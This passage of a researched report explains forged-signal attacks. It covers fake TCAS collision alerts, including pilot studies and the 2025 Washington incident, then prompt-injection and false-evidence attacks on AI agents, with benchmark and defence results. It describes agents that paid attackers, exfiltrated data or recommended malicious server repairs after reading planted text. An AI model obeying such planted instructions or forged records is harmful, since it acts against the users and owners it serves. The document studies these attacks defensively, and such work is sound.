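where ΔT is the time between query and reply. The 3 microseconds (µs) are a fixed pause that an older type of transponder, known as Mode C, makes before it answers. Newer Mode S transponders, which also transmit a unique address for each aircraft, pause for 128 µs, but the principle is the same.

TCAS cannot authenticate a reply, so anyone who answers its queries in the right form and at the right time can make it detect an aircraft that isn't there. The forger can choose any altitude, because TCAS takes it from the reply. The range is harder to forge because, as with lidar, the false aircraft can appear closer than the forger only if the reply comes early. Each microsecond earlier brings it about 150 metres closer.

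To bring the false aircraft 1.9 km closer, the reply has to be early by

2 × 1,900 m / c ≈ 12.7 µs.

Skipping the 3 µs pause gains only 450 metres, so the forger has to start answering before the query has ended. This is possible because a query consists of several pulses, and fast equipment can recognise it before the last one arrives.

TCAS decides whether to give an order mainly by estimating how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest, roughly the range divided by the closing speed. The estimate must fall below a limit that rises from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at cruising height, and the aircraft must also be close in altitude. An airliner approaching at 80 metres per second covers 1.2 km in 15 seconds. A forger on the ground ahead of it doesn't have to simulate the closing speed, because the airliner is already flying towards the transmitter.

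### Thirty pilots in a simulator

The Oxford University study *Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019) tested how pilots would respond to false collision warnings and two other attacks. Thirty pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 each made a practice flight in a simulator and then three more flights, with a different attack on each. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, but not which attacks to expect or when.

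One attack created false aircraft and tried to trigger ten alerts during a flight of about half an hour. Another forged the echo of the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, and set off a "Pull up" warning shortly before landing. GPS spoofing causes similar warnings by a different mechanism. A third attack moved the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway, so that it led to a point about 2 km too far along.

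| Attack | Response of the 30 pilots |
|---|---|
| False aircraft | 26 turned off TCAS orders, and 11 of them turned off TCAS altogether |
| False terrain warning | 20 abandoned the first landing and 10 landed; 12 eventually turned the warning system off |
| Shifted landing beam | 26 abandoned the first landing and 4 landed; the 26 then used another method of approach |

The study reports that pilots switched off the attacked safety system in 38% of cases, which matches 23 of the 60 flights with false aircraft or false terrain warnings. The figure excludes the 15 pilots who left TCAS on but limited it to traffic advisories, although they too had disabled the authority rule.

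The pilots who turned off the orders did so after receiving an average of 4.5. Those who went on to shut TCAS down typically did so after about three more traffic advisories. They complained of extra work and distraction. Four pilots left the orders on. Three of these suspected that the alerts were false but thought it too risky to reduce their protection, and the fourth didn't know that a traffic-only setting existed.

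Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought the false aircraft attack made the flight less safe, compared with 19 for the landing beam attack and 14 for the terrain warning attack. A pilot who can see the runway and is sure of the aircraft's position can reasonably dismiss a terrain warning. A collision warning is harder to dismiss by looking out, because a pilot who sees no other aircraft may have missed one that is there.

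Real crews might keep TCAS on for longer. In the study, an experimenter took the place of a trained colleague and helped with the controls but not with decisions. The pilots also lacked realistic contact with controllers, who could have told them whether radar showed another aircraft. And the simulated attacker covered a large area, whereas a real airliner would soon fly out of range of a single transmitter. All 30 pilots nevertheless said they would have responded to the false aircraft in the same way on a real flight.

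### From simulation to a working transmitter

In the 2020 study, Smith and colleagues examined how often an attacker on the ground could trigger an order. They ran the official code for ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, on 6,000 recorded flight paths around six airports. ACAS X replaces the fixed rules of TCAS with precomputed tables of penalties for possible orders, but it still relies on unauthenticated replies.

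The attack triggered an order on 2,640 of the paths, or 44%, and moved aircraft an average of 590 feet from their original course. The success rate was 79% for flights that stayed between about 2,350 and 13,300 feet, where the researchers had expected a ground transmitter to work best. The attack succeeded against 68% of descending aircraft, the most vulnerable group, compared with 20% of those in level flight. The rate also varied by airport, from 19% at Washington Dulles to 63% at London Heathrow.

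These rates are probably higher than an attacker could achieve at a first attempt. For each path, a program tried up to 20 rounds of adjustments and kept the most disruptive attack, with the transmitter directly below part of the path. The simulation also passed the forged replies straight to the software, without the losses of a real radio link. However, the simulated attacker never replied early, so an attacker with faster equipment might trigger orders from further away. Smith and colleagues concluded that an attacker could cause a disturbance but not steer an aircraft at will, because the responses of other nearby aircraft would be hard to predict.

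The main practical obstacle for an attacker was replying quickly enough. In one earlier experiment, the replies took so long that the false aircraft would have appeared at least 900 km away. *On a Collision Course* (Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2024) presented the first working radio attack. The attack used equipment that cost about $10,000 and triggered orders on a certified aircraft test system in a laboratory. The researchers found that an attacker up to 4.2 km away could make a false aircraft appear on a collision course.

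The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2025), responded on 21 January 2025 with an advisory, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II*, covering two weaknesses the researchers had reported. One lets an attacker make nonexistent aircraft appear and trigger false collision warnings. The other lets an attacker imitate a ground station and turn off collision-avoidance orders on aircraft with older transponders. Airlines can fix the second by upgrading the transponder or moving to ACAS X, but CISA had no remedy for the first. It considered both weaknesses "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting" and knew of no case of either being exploited.

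### The alerts at Washington National

Eight days later, on 29 January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. Wise (2025) reports in *Who Attacked Flights Near the White House?* that TCAS had given the airliner's crew a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the impact. TCAS gives no orders below about 1,000 feet, so it gave none before this collision, which happened at about 300 feet. The same cut-off prevents a forged order from taking an aircraft all the way to the ground.

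On Saturday 1 March, crews approaching the same airport received TCAS orders to descend. The alerts started at 6:09 a.m. and continued on and off for three hours. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from recorded radio conversations and from messages that aircraft broadcast automatically when TCAS gives an order. It counts ten aircraft, eight that received orders and two that received only traffic advisories, although an appendix lists eleven. Three of the crews abandoned their landings.

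The eight aircraft broadcast 110 messages about the intruder. Of these, 106 gave its altitude as 2,300 feet. The other four, all from one aircraft, gave 2,500 feet and probably contained errors. The intruder always appeared within one nautical mile (1.85 km), at a median distance of 370 metres, usually ahead and slightly to the left.

One crew, at about 1,200 feet, reported that "there was something diving straight onto us", according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* (2025). The weather was clear enough for visual approaches, but no pilot saw another aircraft, and controllers had no unexplained traffic on radar.

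Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite, normally records fewer than three TCAS orders a month in that area. In *DCA TCAS Anomalies Explained*, its analysts Hoag and Sirigu ruled out a common fault in which TCAS mistakes an aircraft's own signals for an intruder, because the intruder stayed at the same altitude whatever the height of the approaching aircraft. They thought the intruder might have been airborne, or that a ground transmitter used "for testing or spoofing" might have created it.

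### The government's account and the denial

On 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that the Secret Service and the US Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment in the same radio band as TCAS. He said the FAA had warned both against using that band. Shepardson (2025), in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts*, reports that the FAA's acting head confirmed this account. Cruz said a dozen or more flights were affected, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying the agencies triggered the alerts "inadvertently".

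Two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) gave more detail from FAA briefings in a letter of 14 April. The FAA had analysed the radio spectrum and traced the alerts to Secret Service counter-drone equipment at a nearby Defense Department site. It had approved the equipment for a certain frequency range, with filters to protect neighbouring bands, but found that the Secret Service had operated it outside those limits and without the required notice. According to the letter, there were ten orders and three abandoned landings, and Coast Guard aircraft were among those affected. The letter also mentions an internal investigation by the Department of Homeland Security, the Secret Service's parent department.

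The Secret Service told FLYING that it "did not conduct any drone system testing" in the capital region that day. This contradicts Cruz, but not necessarily the FAA's finding, because the Secret Service could have switched on the equipment in response to a suspected drone rather than to test it. The House letter asked whether the activation had been a test or a response to a possible threat. The Navy did not reply to FLYING's request for comment.

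### The case for a deliberate injection

Longo and colleagues argue that someone created the intruder with forged replies. They rule out a fault in the aircraft because different models, built between 2004 and 2021, showed the same intruder for three hours. They also draw a circle around each aircraft at the reported range of the intruder. If a transponder at a fixed point had replied normally, the circles would cross at that point. They do not, so either the intruder was moving with the traffic or the timing of its replies was false.

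A conventional aircraft that close would probably have been visible. A drone would have needed to follow one airliner after another at about 80 metres per second while holding its altitude. Longo and colleagues therefore think the most likely explanation is a ground transmitter whose signals made it appear closer than it was.

Researchers built a device that imitates a Mode C transponder and replies early, to test whether it could appear closer than it was. In a shielded enclosure, it reduced its apparent range by an average of 1.9 km and answered every altitude query. This shows that the timing is achievable, but the test did not measure whether a TCAS unit would give an order in response. The device also lacked the amplifier that an attacker would need to reach aircraft.

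The researchers also estimated where the transmitter was. Their program starts with 1,000 possible positions. For each message from an aircraft, it gives more weight to positions that fit the reported direction and range, allowing for measurement error and early replies. It then discards unlikely positions and tries new ones near the likely ones. In simulations of the kind of attack that best fits the Washington data, the median error was 855 metres.

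Less than 40 minutes into the incident, after two aircraft had met the intruder, the program had narrowed the source's location to an area of about 4.3 km². This is a 33% confidence area, so even if all the method's assumptions hold, there is a two-in-three chance that the transmitter was outside it. By the method's formula, a 95% confidence area would cover about 32 km².

With all the data, the most likely position was about 900 metres from the centre of P-56B, a small zone of restricted airspace near the approach path. The paper gives P-56B a score of 94.1%, but this compares the zone with the most likely position and is not the probability that the transmitter was inside it. The method assumes a single, stationary transmitter. A moving source would usually have spread the estimate over a much larger area, so the compact result gives that assumption some support.

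### Where the accounts agree and conflict

In both accounts, the intruder did not exist and the signals came from the ground near the approach path. The FAA and Longo's team used different methods to place the source there, so that conclusion is fairly secure. They may have identified the same location, but the House letter does not name the Defense Department site.

Cruz disagrees with Longo and colleagues about what the transmitter was doing. Cruz described interference, which would be expected to block or garble genuine replies. It is harder to see how interference could produce a steady altitude of 2,300 feet and plausible ranges on eight aircraft. Those readings favour the view that the equipment was sending well-formed replies, but they do not show that the sender was hostile. Longo and colleagues suggest that a counter-drone system could inject false traffic to keep aircraft out of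 a protected area, and note that the Secret Service is legally allowed to use active systems near P-56B. They add that a foreign state could place a transmitter there to cast suspicion on the government.

Their paper nevertheless claims at one point to show that a live cyberattack on TCAS has already occurred. The evidence for false replies from the ground is much stronger than the evidence for an attacker. Government equipment is the more likely source, because the FAA traced the signals to a particular system and the agency's acting head publicly confirmed the account. An outside attacker would have had to operate near the same place during the same three hours by coincidence, or successfully frame the Secret Service.

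The equipment's logs could resolve most of the uncertainty by showing whether the equipment was on when the alerts began and off when they ended. The FAA's recordings of the spectrum should show whether the signals were noise or transponder replies. If they were replies, engineers could run the same equipment beside a TCAS unit in a shielded room and see whether an intruder appeared at 2,300 feet.

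Neither the FAA nor the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, had published an explanation when Longo and colleagues wrote their paper. No official finding appears to have been made public since, and neither have any answers to the House letter, which were due by 21 April 2025. Longo and colleagues said that CISA was updating its advisory, but the advisory's revision history still lists only the original publication. CISA's reassurance about laboratory conditions looks weak under either account, because a transmitter outside any laboratory made TCAS give false orders to passenger airliners.

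### When crews stop obeying

In the simulator, an attacker who could only create false aircraft led pilots to switch off avoidance orders on 26 of 30 flights, which also suppressed genuine orders. If the crew left the orders off after flying out of the attacker's range, they would continue to miss genuine ones. Other aircraft would also be at greater risk, because in a real encounter a crew that receives no orders leaves the other aircraft to avoid the collision alone.

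The traffic-only setting is a reasonable compromise for a crew that has received several false orders, because it still shows where other aircraft are. Smith and colleagues call it a fair balance. But a crew receiving its first order has little basis for choosing it, and the Washington crews mostly encountered the intruder once or twice as they flew past. Nothing in the radio conversations that Longo and colleagues quote suggests that any of these crews turned TCAS off.

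If a collision is again assumed to be 10,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, a crew would have been right to ignore an order by the end of that morning. At the normal rate of at most three a month, one would expect about 0.0125 genuine orders in three hours, compared with about ten false ones, so an order had about a 1 in 800 chance of concerning a real aircraft. By the threshold derived earlier, obeying would make sense only if at least one genuine order in 12 prevented a collision. That is not credible, because crews worldwide received more than 5,000 orders in February 2025, according to Hoag and Sirigu, and one in 12 would mean some 400 collisions avoided in that month.

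If a collision is a million times as bad, however, obeying makes sense if at least one in 1,250 genuine orders prevents a collision. The million-to-one ratio may be closer to the truth, since Smith and colleagues estimate that an abandoned landing and second approach in a Boeing 737 uses only about $216 of fuel. But a sudden descent near the ground is also dangerous, and nobody can weigh all this in five seconds. Controllers on the ground are better placed to decide, because they hear about every alert and could reroute arrivals.

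Pilots' doubts about the warnings at least limit how often the same forgery can work. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) lists a version of the collision avoidance system ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. If such an aircraft obeyed every order automatically, repeated false orders would keep working unless its designers or a remote operator had set some limit.

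## Instructions hidden in what AI agents read, from 2022

Prompt injection is text planted in material that an AI agent reads, which the agent then obeys as an instruction. The attacker doesn't have to work out what evidence would satisfy an authority rule, because the planted text works like a new rule. A forged reply can only make TCAS order an airliner to climb, descend or level off, but planted text might make an agent send messages, pay bills or edit files if it has the tools, and the attacker can ask for these actions in ordinary words.

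### One stream of text

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. If I is the developer's standing instructions, U the user's request and D a document the agent has opened, the model computes

next token = f(I + U + D),

where + means joining the texts end to end. Markers separate the parts, and training teaches the model to give I and U priority over D. But this priority is only a learned tendency, and nothing in f stops words in D from affecting the output in the way that words in U do.

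Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed database commands into a web form and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that language models have no such separation, so guardrails can only make it less likely that a model will treat data as a command.

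A planted sentence becomes an action through a tool call. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's invoices:

1. The model outputs a request, in a fixed format, to read the inbox.
2. An ordinary program that runs alongside the model recognises the format, fetches the emails and adds their text to the sequence. One email is from an attacker and contains a request to change a supplier's bank details.
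3. The model predicts what comes next. This should be a summary, but if the planted sentence has enough influence, it is a request to change the bank details.
4. The program recognises the format again and makes the change, provided that the agent has permission.

At the last step, the program can't detect whose words led to the tool call, because the call would look the same if the user had asked for it.

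An agent can't ignore every instruction in a document either, because someone who asks it to install a program wants it to follow the steps on the program's website. As with the refund email described earlier, the wording alone may not show whether an instruction is legitimate.

### From a chatbot trick to an attack on agents

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that users could make GPT-3, an early language model, drop its developer's instructions by telling it to ignore them. Simon Willison, a British programmer, named the trick prompt injection, after SQL injection. It did little harm at first, because the person who typed the text was usually the only one who saw the result.

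In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues planted instructions in material that a model would retrieve for someone else, such as a web page. This form of attack, called indirect prompt injection, lets an outsider instruct a user's agent without direct access to it. In one demonstration, an email assistant followed instructions in a message and forwarded it to the user's contacts, so the attack could spread by itself.

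In 2025, Ben Nassi, who had earlier projected false pedestrians in front of cars, and his colleagues used calendar invitations to attack Google's Gemini assistant. When the user asked about upcoming appointments, the text of an invitation could lead the assistant to open the windows or switch on the boiler in a connected home. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four more research teams that compromised AI agents within ten days in July 2026, through routes ranging from a browser extension to an agent's stored memory.

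### Notes on a suspect's disk

Investigators have begun to use AI agents to search seized computers. Prompt injection is a risk here because the suspect may have written much of the material that the agent has to read closely.

Breitinger and colleagues planted notes in made-up disk images and had an agent examine them using Autopsy, a forensic program. The agent used gemma-4-12b, a small model that runs on a local computer.

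| Planted note | What the agent did | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| A false report that two photographs of rhinoceroses showed a triceratops, with an order to drop the old label | Answered that no pictures were classified as rhinoceroses | Reading only |
| An order to record a disk fault in the investigator's working folder | Located the folder and wrote a file there that called the disk's data unreliable | Writing files |
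| An order to register the case at a web address before reporting any findings | Contacted the address, which could alert a suspect | Network |

The first note combined a false claim with an order. (Planted claims without orders are a separate attack, and filters for orders miss them.) The agent could not check the claim because its connection to Autopsy transmitted only text. When the researchers gave the same model access to the images, it reported that the note contradicted them. This fix worked for one of the two models they tried.

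In the third demonstration, the model mentioned a possible attack in its written reasoning, but the agent contacted the address anyway. A defence that depends on the model noticing the attack would have failed.

Each demonstration was a single run, so the study gives no success rates. In many other trials, the attack failed because the agent never opened the note. Larger models also followed the note's instructions less often. Autopsy itself gave the agent no way to write files or use the network. The investigator had to add those tools and approve their use, although one click could approve everything in advance.

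A real suspect would have some advantages that the researchers did not use. White text on a white page is invisible to a person reading the document, but ordinary extraction software passes it to the model. A supplier of forensic software also ships the same prompts to every customer, so an attacker with a copy could test notes until one worked. Breitinger and colleagues have not yet tested commercial products.

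### Live websites and phishing emails

Criminals have already tried prompt injection on live websites. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One site imitated the documentation of a software library. Its hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to pay the attacker in cryptocurrency.

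Zscaler ran its own agent on the site with 26 language models, and four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the payment. The test took place in a closed environment, so it shows that the scam could work, but not that anyone's agent had paid.

The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present itself as the authoritative version. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated it as legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with. When Zscaler supplied the real site as a reference, the imitation fooled none of the models.

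Phishing emails can target a person and an AI assistant at once. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports on one that the security company Barracuda analysed in October. It carried a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden text that could make their assistant describe the message as urgent. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice contained hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority. An employee would still have to send the money, but the request would seem to come from the company's own software. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign behind the first email was.

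### Signs that steer vehicles and robots

Some robots and experimental vehicles use vision-language models, which take images as well as text and can read words in a scene. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction by writing it on a sign.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, distinguish planted signs from the camera attacks described earlier. A projected pedestrian or a laser makes the camera produce false data. With a planted sign, the camera works correctly and the model reads the words correctly, but it treats them as a command. Cross-checking sensors does not help, because the sign is really there and a second camera will show it too.

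Luis Burbano and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested such signs in 2025. They used a program to search for effective wording and varied the signs' appearance. The attacks succeeded in up to 95.5% of trials against a system that tracks objects from the air, 81.8% against a driving system and 68.1% against a drone choosing where to land. A sign could lead the drone to treat an unsafe roof as safe to land on. The team also steered a small robotic car with printed signs, but did not test a commercial vehicle.

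Ignoring all written words would be a poor defence for a vehicle, which has to obey temporary speed limits and diversions. Human drivers face the same problem with fake road signs, but they can often recognise that an instruction makes no sense. A vehicle could have a similar safeguard if a separate system that does not read signs checked the planned route for people and obstacles.

### Success rates in 2026

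Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. One widely used test, from the security company Gray Swan, contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, including coding and operating a computer through its screen. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

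| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.0% |

Anthropic published this comparison, and its own models did best. Small differences probably mean little, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

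The ranking also depends on the task. In Anthropic's test of agents that use a web browser, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 without extra safeguards, but 0.93% against Sonnet 5, which had done worse on Gray Swan's test.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user types the malicious text, but on 3.77% of indirect attacks, in which the text is hidden in emails, web pages and other material. The two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks. These rates are shares of attempts in test environments and don't measure a real company's chance of a breach.

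All these figures date from the summer of 2026 or earlier, and they may not hold for the strongest models at the end of the year, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Developers evidently still regard the problem as open, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, and Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, both have sections on prompt injection. PromptArmor, a security company, claims that its benchmark *FrontierBreach* is the only known one in which attacks have worked against the Gemini 4 Carbon version. If so, that version is unusually resistant, though some attacks still succeed.

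### Attackers who adapt

A test that uses a fixed list of attacks measures their average success. If s(a) is the chance that a planted text a will work, the result for n texts is

(s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)) / n.

A real attacker has no reason to use a text with only an average success rate. An attacker who can try a text, see how the model responds and rewrite it will end up with a success rate close to the highest s(a) they can reach. Developers can train a model on known attacks, which improves its score against those attacks but may help less against untried ones.

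A defence called spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. In its developers' tests, as Breitinger and colleagues recount, it cut attack success from over 50% to below 2%, though the developers warned that an attacker who knew a fixed marking scheme could imitate it. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked spotlighting and 11 other published defences with methods that adapted to each. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original studies had reported rates near zero.

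An attacker can improve the odds of success just by trying repeatedly. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a single attack on an agent operating a computer's screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

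If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. The measured rate was no higher than that after 200 attempts, so some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others. An attacker who can find the easy ones will succeed more often than the 17.8% average per attempt.

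Models can also do well against attackers who adapt. Digital Applied (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. But a developer's test covers only the attacks that its simulated attacker was able to find.

### Are training and filters enough?

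Developers can point to rapid improvement. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it rewards for finding attacks. It then trains its models to resist those attacks. Anthropic's Auto Mode setting adds two layers of software around the model. One scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. With Auto Mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios.

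If a model obeys 3.7% of attacks and each of two filters misses one in ten, only about one attack in 2,700 gets through, provided the failures are independent. But the same wording may mislead both the model and a filter built on a similar model, just as one forged GPS signal can mislead several instruments. The 129 scenarios were also not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they had been, zero successful attacks would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

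Security researchers object to relying on percentages. Willison has long argued that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The two sides disagree more about what an agent can safely do at a given attack success rate than about the measurements. By the earlier reasoning about forgers, an attack is worthwhile if its chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds its cost. Suppose sending a malicious email costs a tenth of a cent. If 3.77% of attacks succeed, the attacker profits when a success is worth more than about 3 cents. At 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's test, a success must be worth more than 50 cents. The improvement protects most of the people who would have lost money, but it does not deter anyone who hopes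 to redirect an invoice payment. Finding a text that works also costs money, but the attacker can spread that cost over everyone who uses the same product.

Developers' measures therefore seem good enough for an agent that can do only minor, reversible harm, but not for one that can send large payments unsupervised. Barracuda likewise recommends human approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details, on top of filters. Taking away an agent's tools also limits what an attacker can gain. But Breitinger and colleagues point out that while such restrictions protect an investigator's workstation, the investigator can still reach a wrong conclusion, because an agent that can only read may still give a false answer.

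## Forged alerts and records against AI agents, from 2025

In a false-evidence attack, someone plants false facts rather than instructions, so that an AI agent does harm by following its own rules. Suppose an agent settles disputes over damaged goods, and the order record shows that a buyer should get $899.99 back. A buyer who plants an instruction to refund $1,074.99 is attempting prompt injection, while one who writes in the complaint that $1,074.99 is the authorised amount is attempting a false-evidence attack. An agent that believes the false claim still settles the dispute, as its owner asked, but pays too much.

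The example comes from *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers. They call both versions prompt injection because they define an attack by its source's authority, not its wording. Planted text is an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. A buyer may explain why they want a refund but may not decide how much the platform owes. If the agent only has to report the buyer's reasons, a lie about the damage is ordinary misinformation, which the agent would usually need independent evidence to detect.

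These attacks can also endanger a user's health. In *Risky-Bench*, a set of tests for shopping and travel agents, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had information about its user's allergy but ordered a product containing the allergen because an attacker had altered the product details.

### Filters that look for orders

Zhang and colleagues built 90 test cases in which an agent works as an office assistant, maintains a software project or settles marketplace disputes. For each case they wrote up to six kinds of planted text, all aimed at the same harmful result. The table gives the average success rate against five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. The filter uses a language model to find and remove planted text that conflicts with the user's request.

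| What the planted text targets | Refund example | No defence | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Orders the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Claims that policy adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | Claims that a smaller refund will cause a payment dispute | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | Claims that the system cannot process a smaller sum | 19.0% | 3.9% |
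| The meaning of a figure | Claims that the displayed sum leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | Claims that the larger sum is the authorised one | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter stopped most of the orders but only about a third of the successful attacks that misstated the current facts. On the two models the team examined more closely, the filter completely removed 78–85% of the orders and 26–34% of the texts that misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure. The gap remained when the team reworded the attacks to make them harder to detect.

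One defence that restricts the agent's tools reduced the attack's average success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the agent needs the refund tool for its job and the attack changes only the refund amount. A stricter defence, which accepts amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, cut the rate to 1.3%. But with that defence the agents completed only 13.3% of their tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 95.3% without it.

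In every case, the user's request specified which source should settle the disputed point. Many real requests don't, so agents in ordinary use may be easier to mislead than these figures suggest.

A forger can also misstate where evidence came from. An agent typically receives an email as a record with separate fields, of which the email service fills in the sender and the outsider writes the body. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, showed that body text imitating the layout of a record can make a model see a second email from someone the user trusts. An ordinary program would reject an inexact imitation, but language models often accepted one. If I stands for the instructions, T for trusted data, U for outsiders' data and A for the planted text, the attack works when

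model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U).

The model treats A as trusted data, whereas in prompt injection it treats A as part of I.

In one demonstration, a proposed change to a software project came with a record of a code inspection that never happened. Three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, accepted the forged record and moved to merge the malicious change. They asked the user for permission first, but the reasoning they showed relied on the forged record, which made the change look safe.

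In tests with GPT-5.2 against leading defences, planted orders succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time. For data in JSON, a common format, adding random characters that an outsider cannot predict to the field names cut the attack success rate across six models from 31–43% to at most 3%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports the researchers sent them.

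### A false diagnosis in the server logs

Some companies use AI in IT operations ("AIOps"), including agents that repair computer systems. When monitoring software raises an alert, the agent reads the logs, looks for the cause, and recommends or carries out a repair. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2025, later at USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed how an outsider can choose the repair.

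An outsider can put text into a company's server log by sending requests that fail, because a well-designed server records what the visitor asked for so that engineers can investigate. This text looks like inside information because the company's own software wrote it. For the same reason, cryptographic proof that the server wrote the log would not expose the forgery.

The attacker needs no account on the system and no knowledge of the agent. An automated tool searches the public website for places that accept input, then sends faulty requests containing the planted text. The text gives a plausible cause for the errors and a matching repair. The errors also trigger the agent, since in these tests more than 100 of them within a minute set off an alert. The attacker therefore supplies both the alert and its explanation, whereas the forger who exploited automatic blocking in 1998 needed only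 the alert. The planted text suggests an action as well as claiming a fact, and the agent adopts the suggestion as the solution to a problem it already had to solve.

In one run, the agent was maintaining a social network. It checked network and memory measurements, then read the web server's log and concluded that an outdated server was causing the errors. It recommended an upgrade from a software source the attacker had named. The agent also looked up the server's exact version and added it to the diagnosis, although the planted text had not mentioned it. An engineer reviewing the recommendation would have seen accurate internal details supporting a false conclusion.

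Pasquini and colleagues tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, with five runs of each. The attack succeeded in about 90% of the 180 runs.

| What varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade to a vulnerable version 93%, malicious software source 88%, weaker security setting 88% |

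The hotel application was the hardest to attack because outsiders could write only to its records of requested web addresses, and the encoding of those addresses garbled the text. Downgrades worked best, probably because they most resemble a normal repair. The attack also worked without an alert, when the agent inspected the system on a schedule. In that test, the agent chose the attacker's repair in 11 of 15 runs, even with the design and model that had been hardest to fool.

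A run counted as a success if the agent's repair matched the one the attacker wanted, so the 90% measures bad decisions, not completed break-ins. A language model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand. Both tested models are old as of late 2026. The attack failed more often against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o, so current models may do considerably better.

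The researchers also replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt injections, in the setup that had been easiest to attack. None worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of those runs and mostly ignored it in the rest. Two detectors, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2, flagged none of the false diagnoses, and a third, DataSentinel, flagged 15%. These tools are designed to detect attempts to take over a model, whereas a false diagnosis reads like a note from an engineer. The researchers also ran the detectors on each line separately, which left little chance of detecting that repair advice did not belong in a username field.

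### Forged reports outside the laboratory

In June 2026 Tenet Security described a similar attack on coding agents, which it called "agentjacking". The attack used Sentry, a service that collects software error reports. According to The Hacker News (2026), Sentry accepts a report from anyone who has a project's DSN, the identifier that routes reports to that project. A connector then passes the report to AI agents as trusted system output, and a forged report can lead an agent to run the attacker's code on a programmer's computer.

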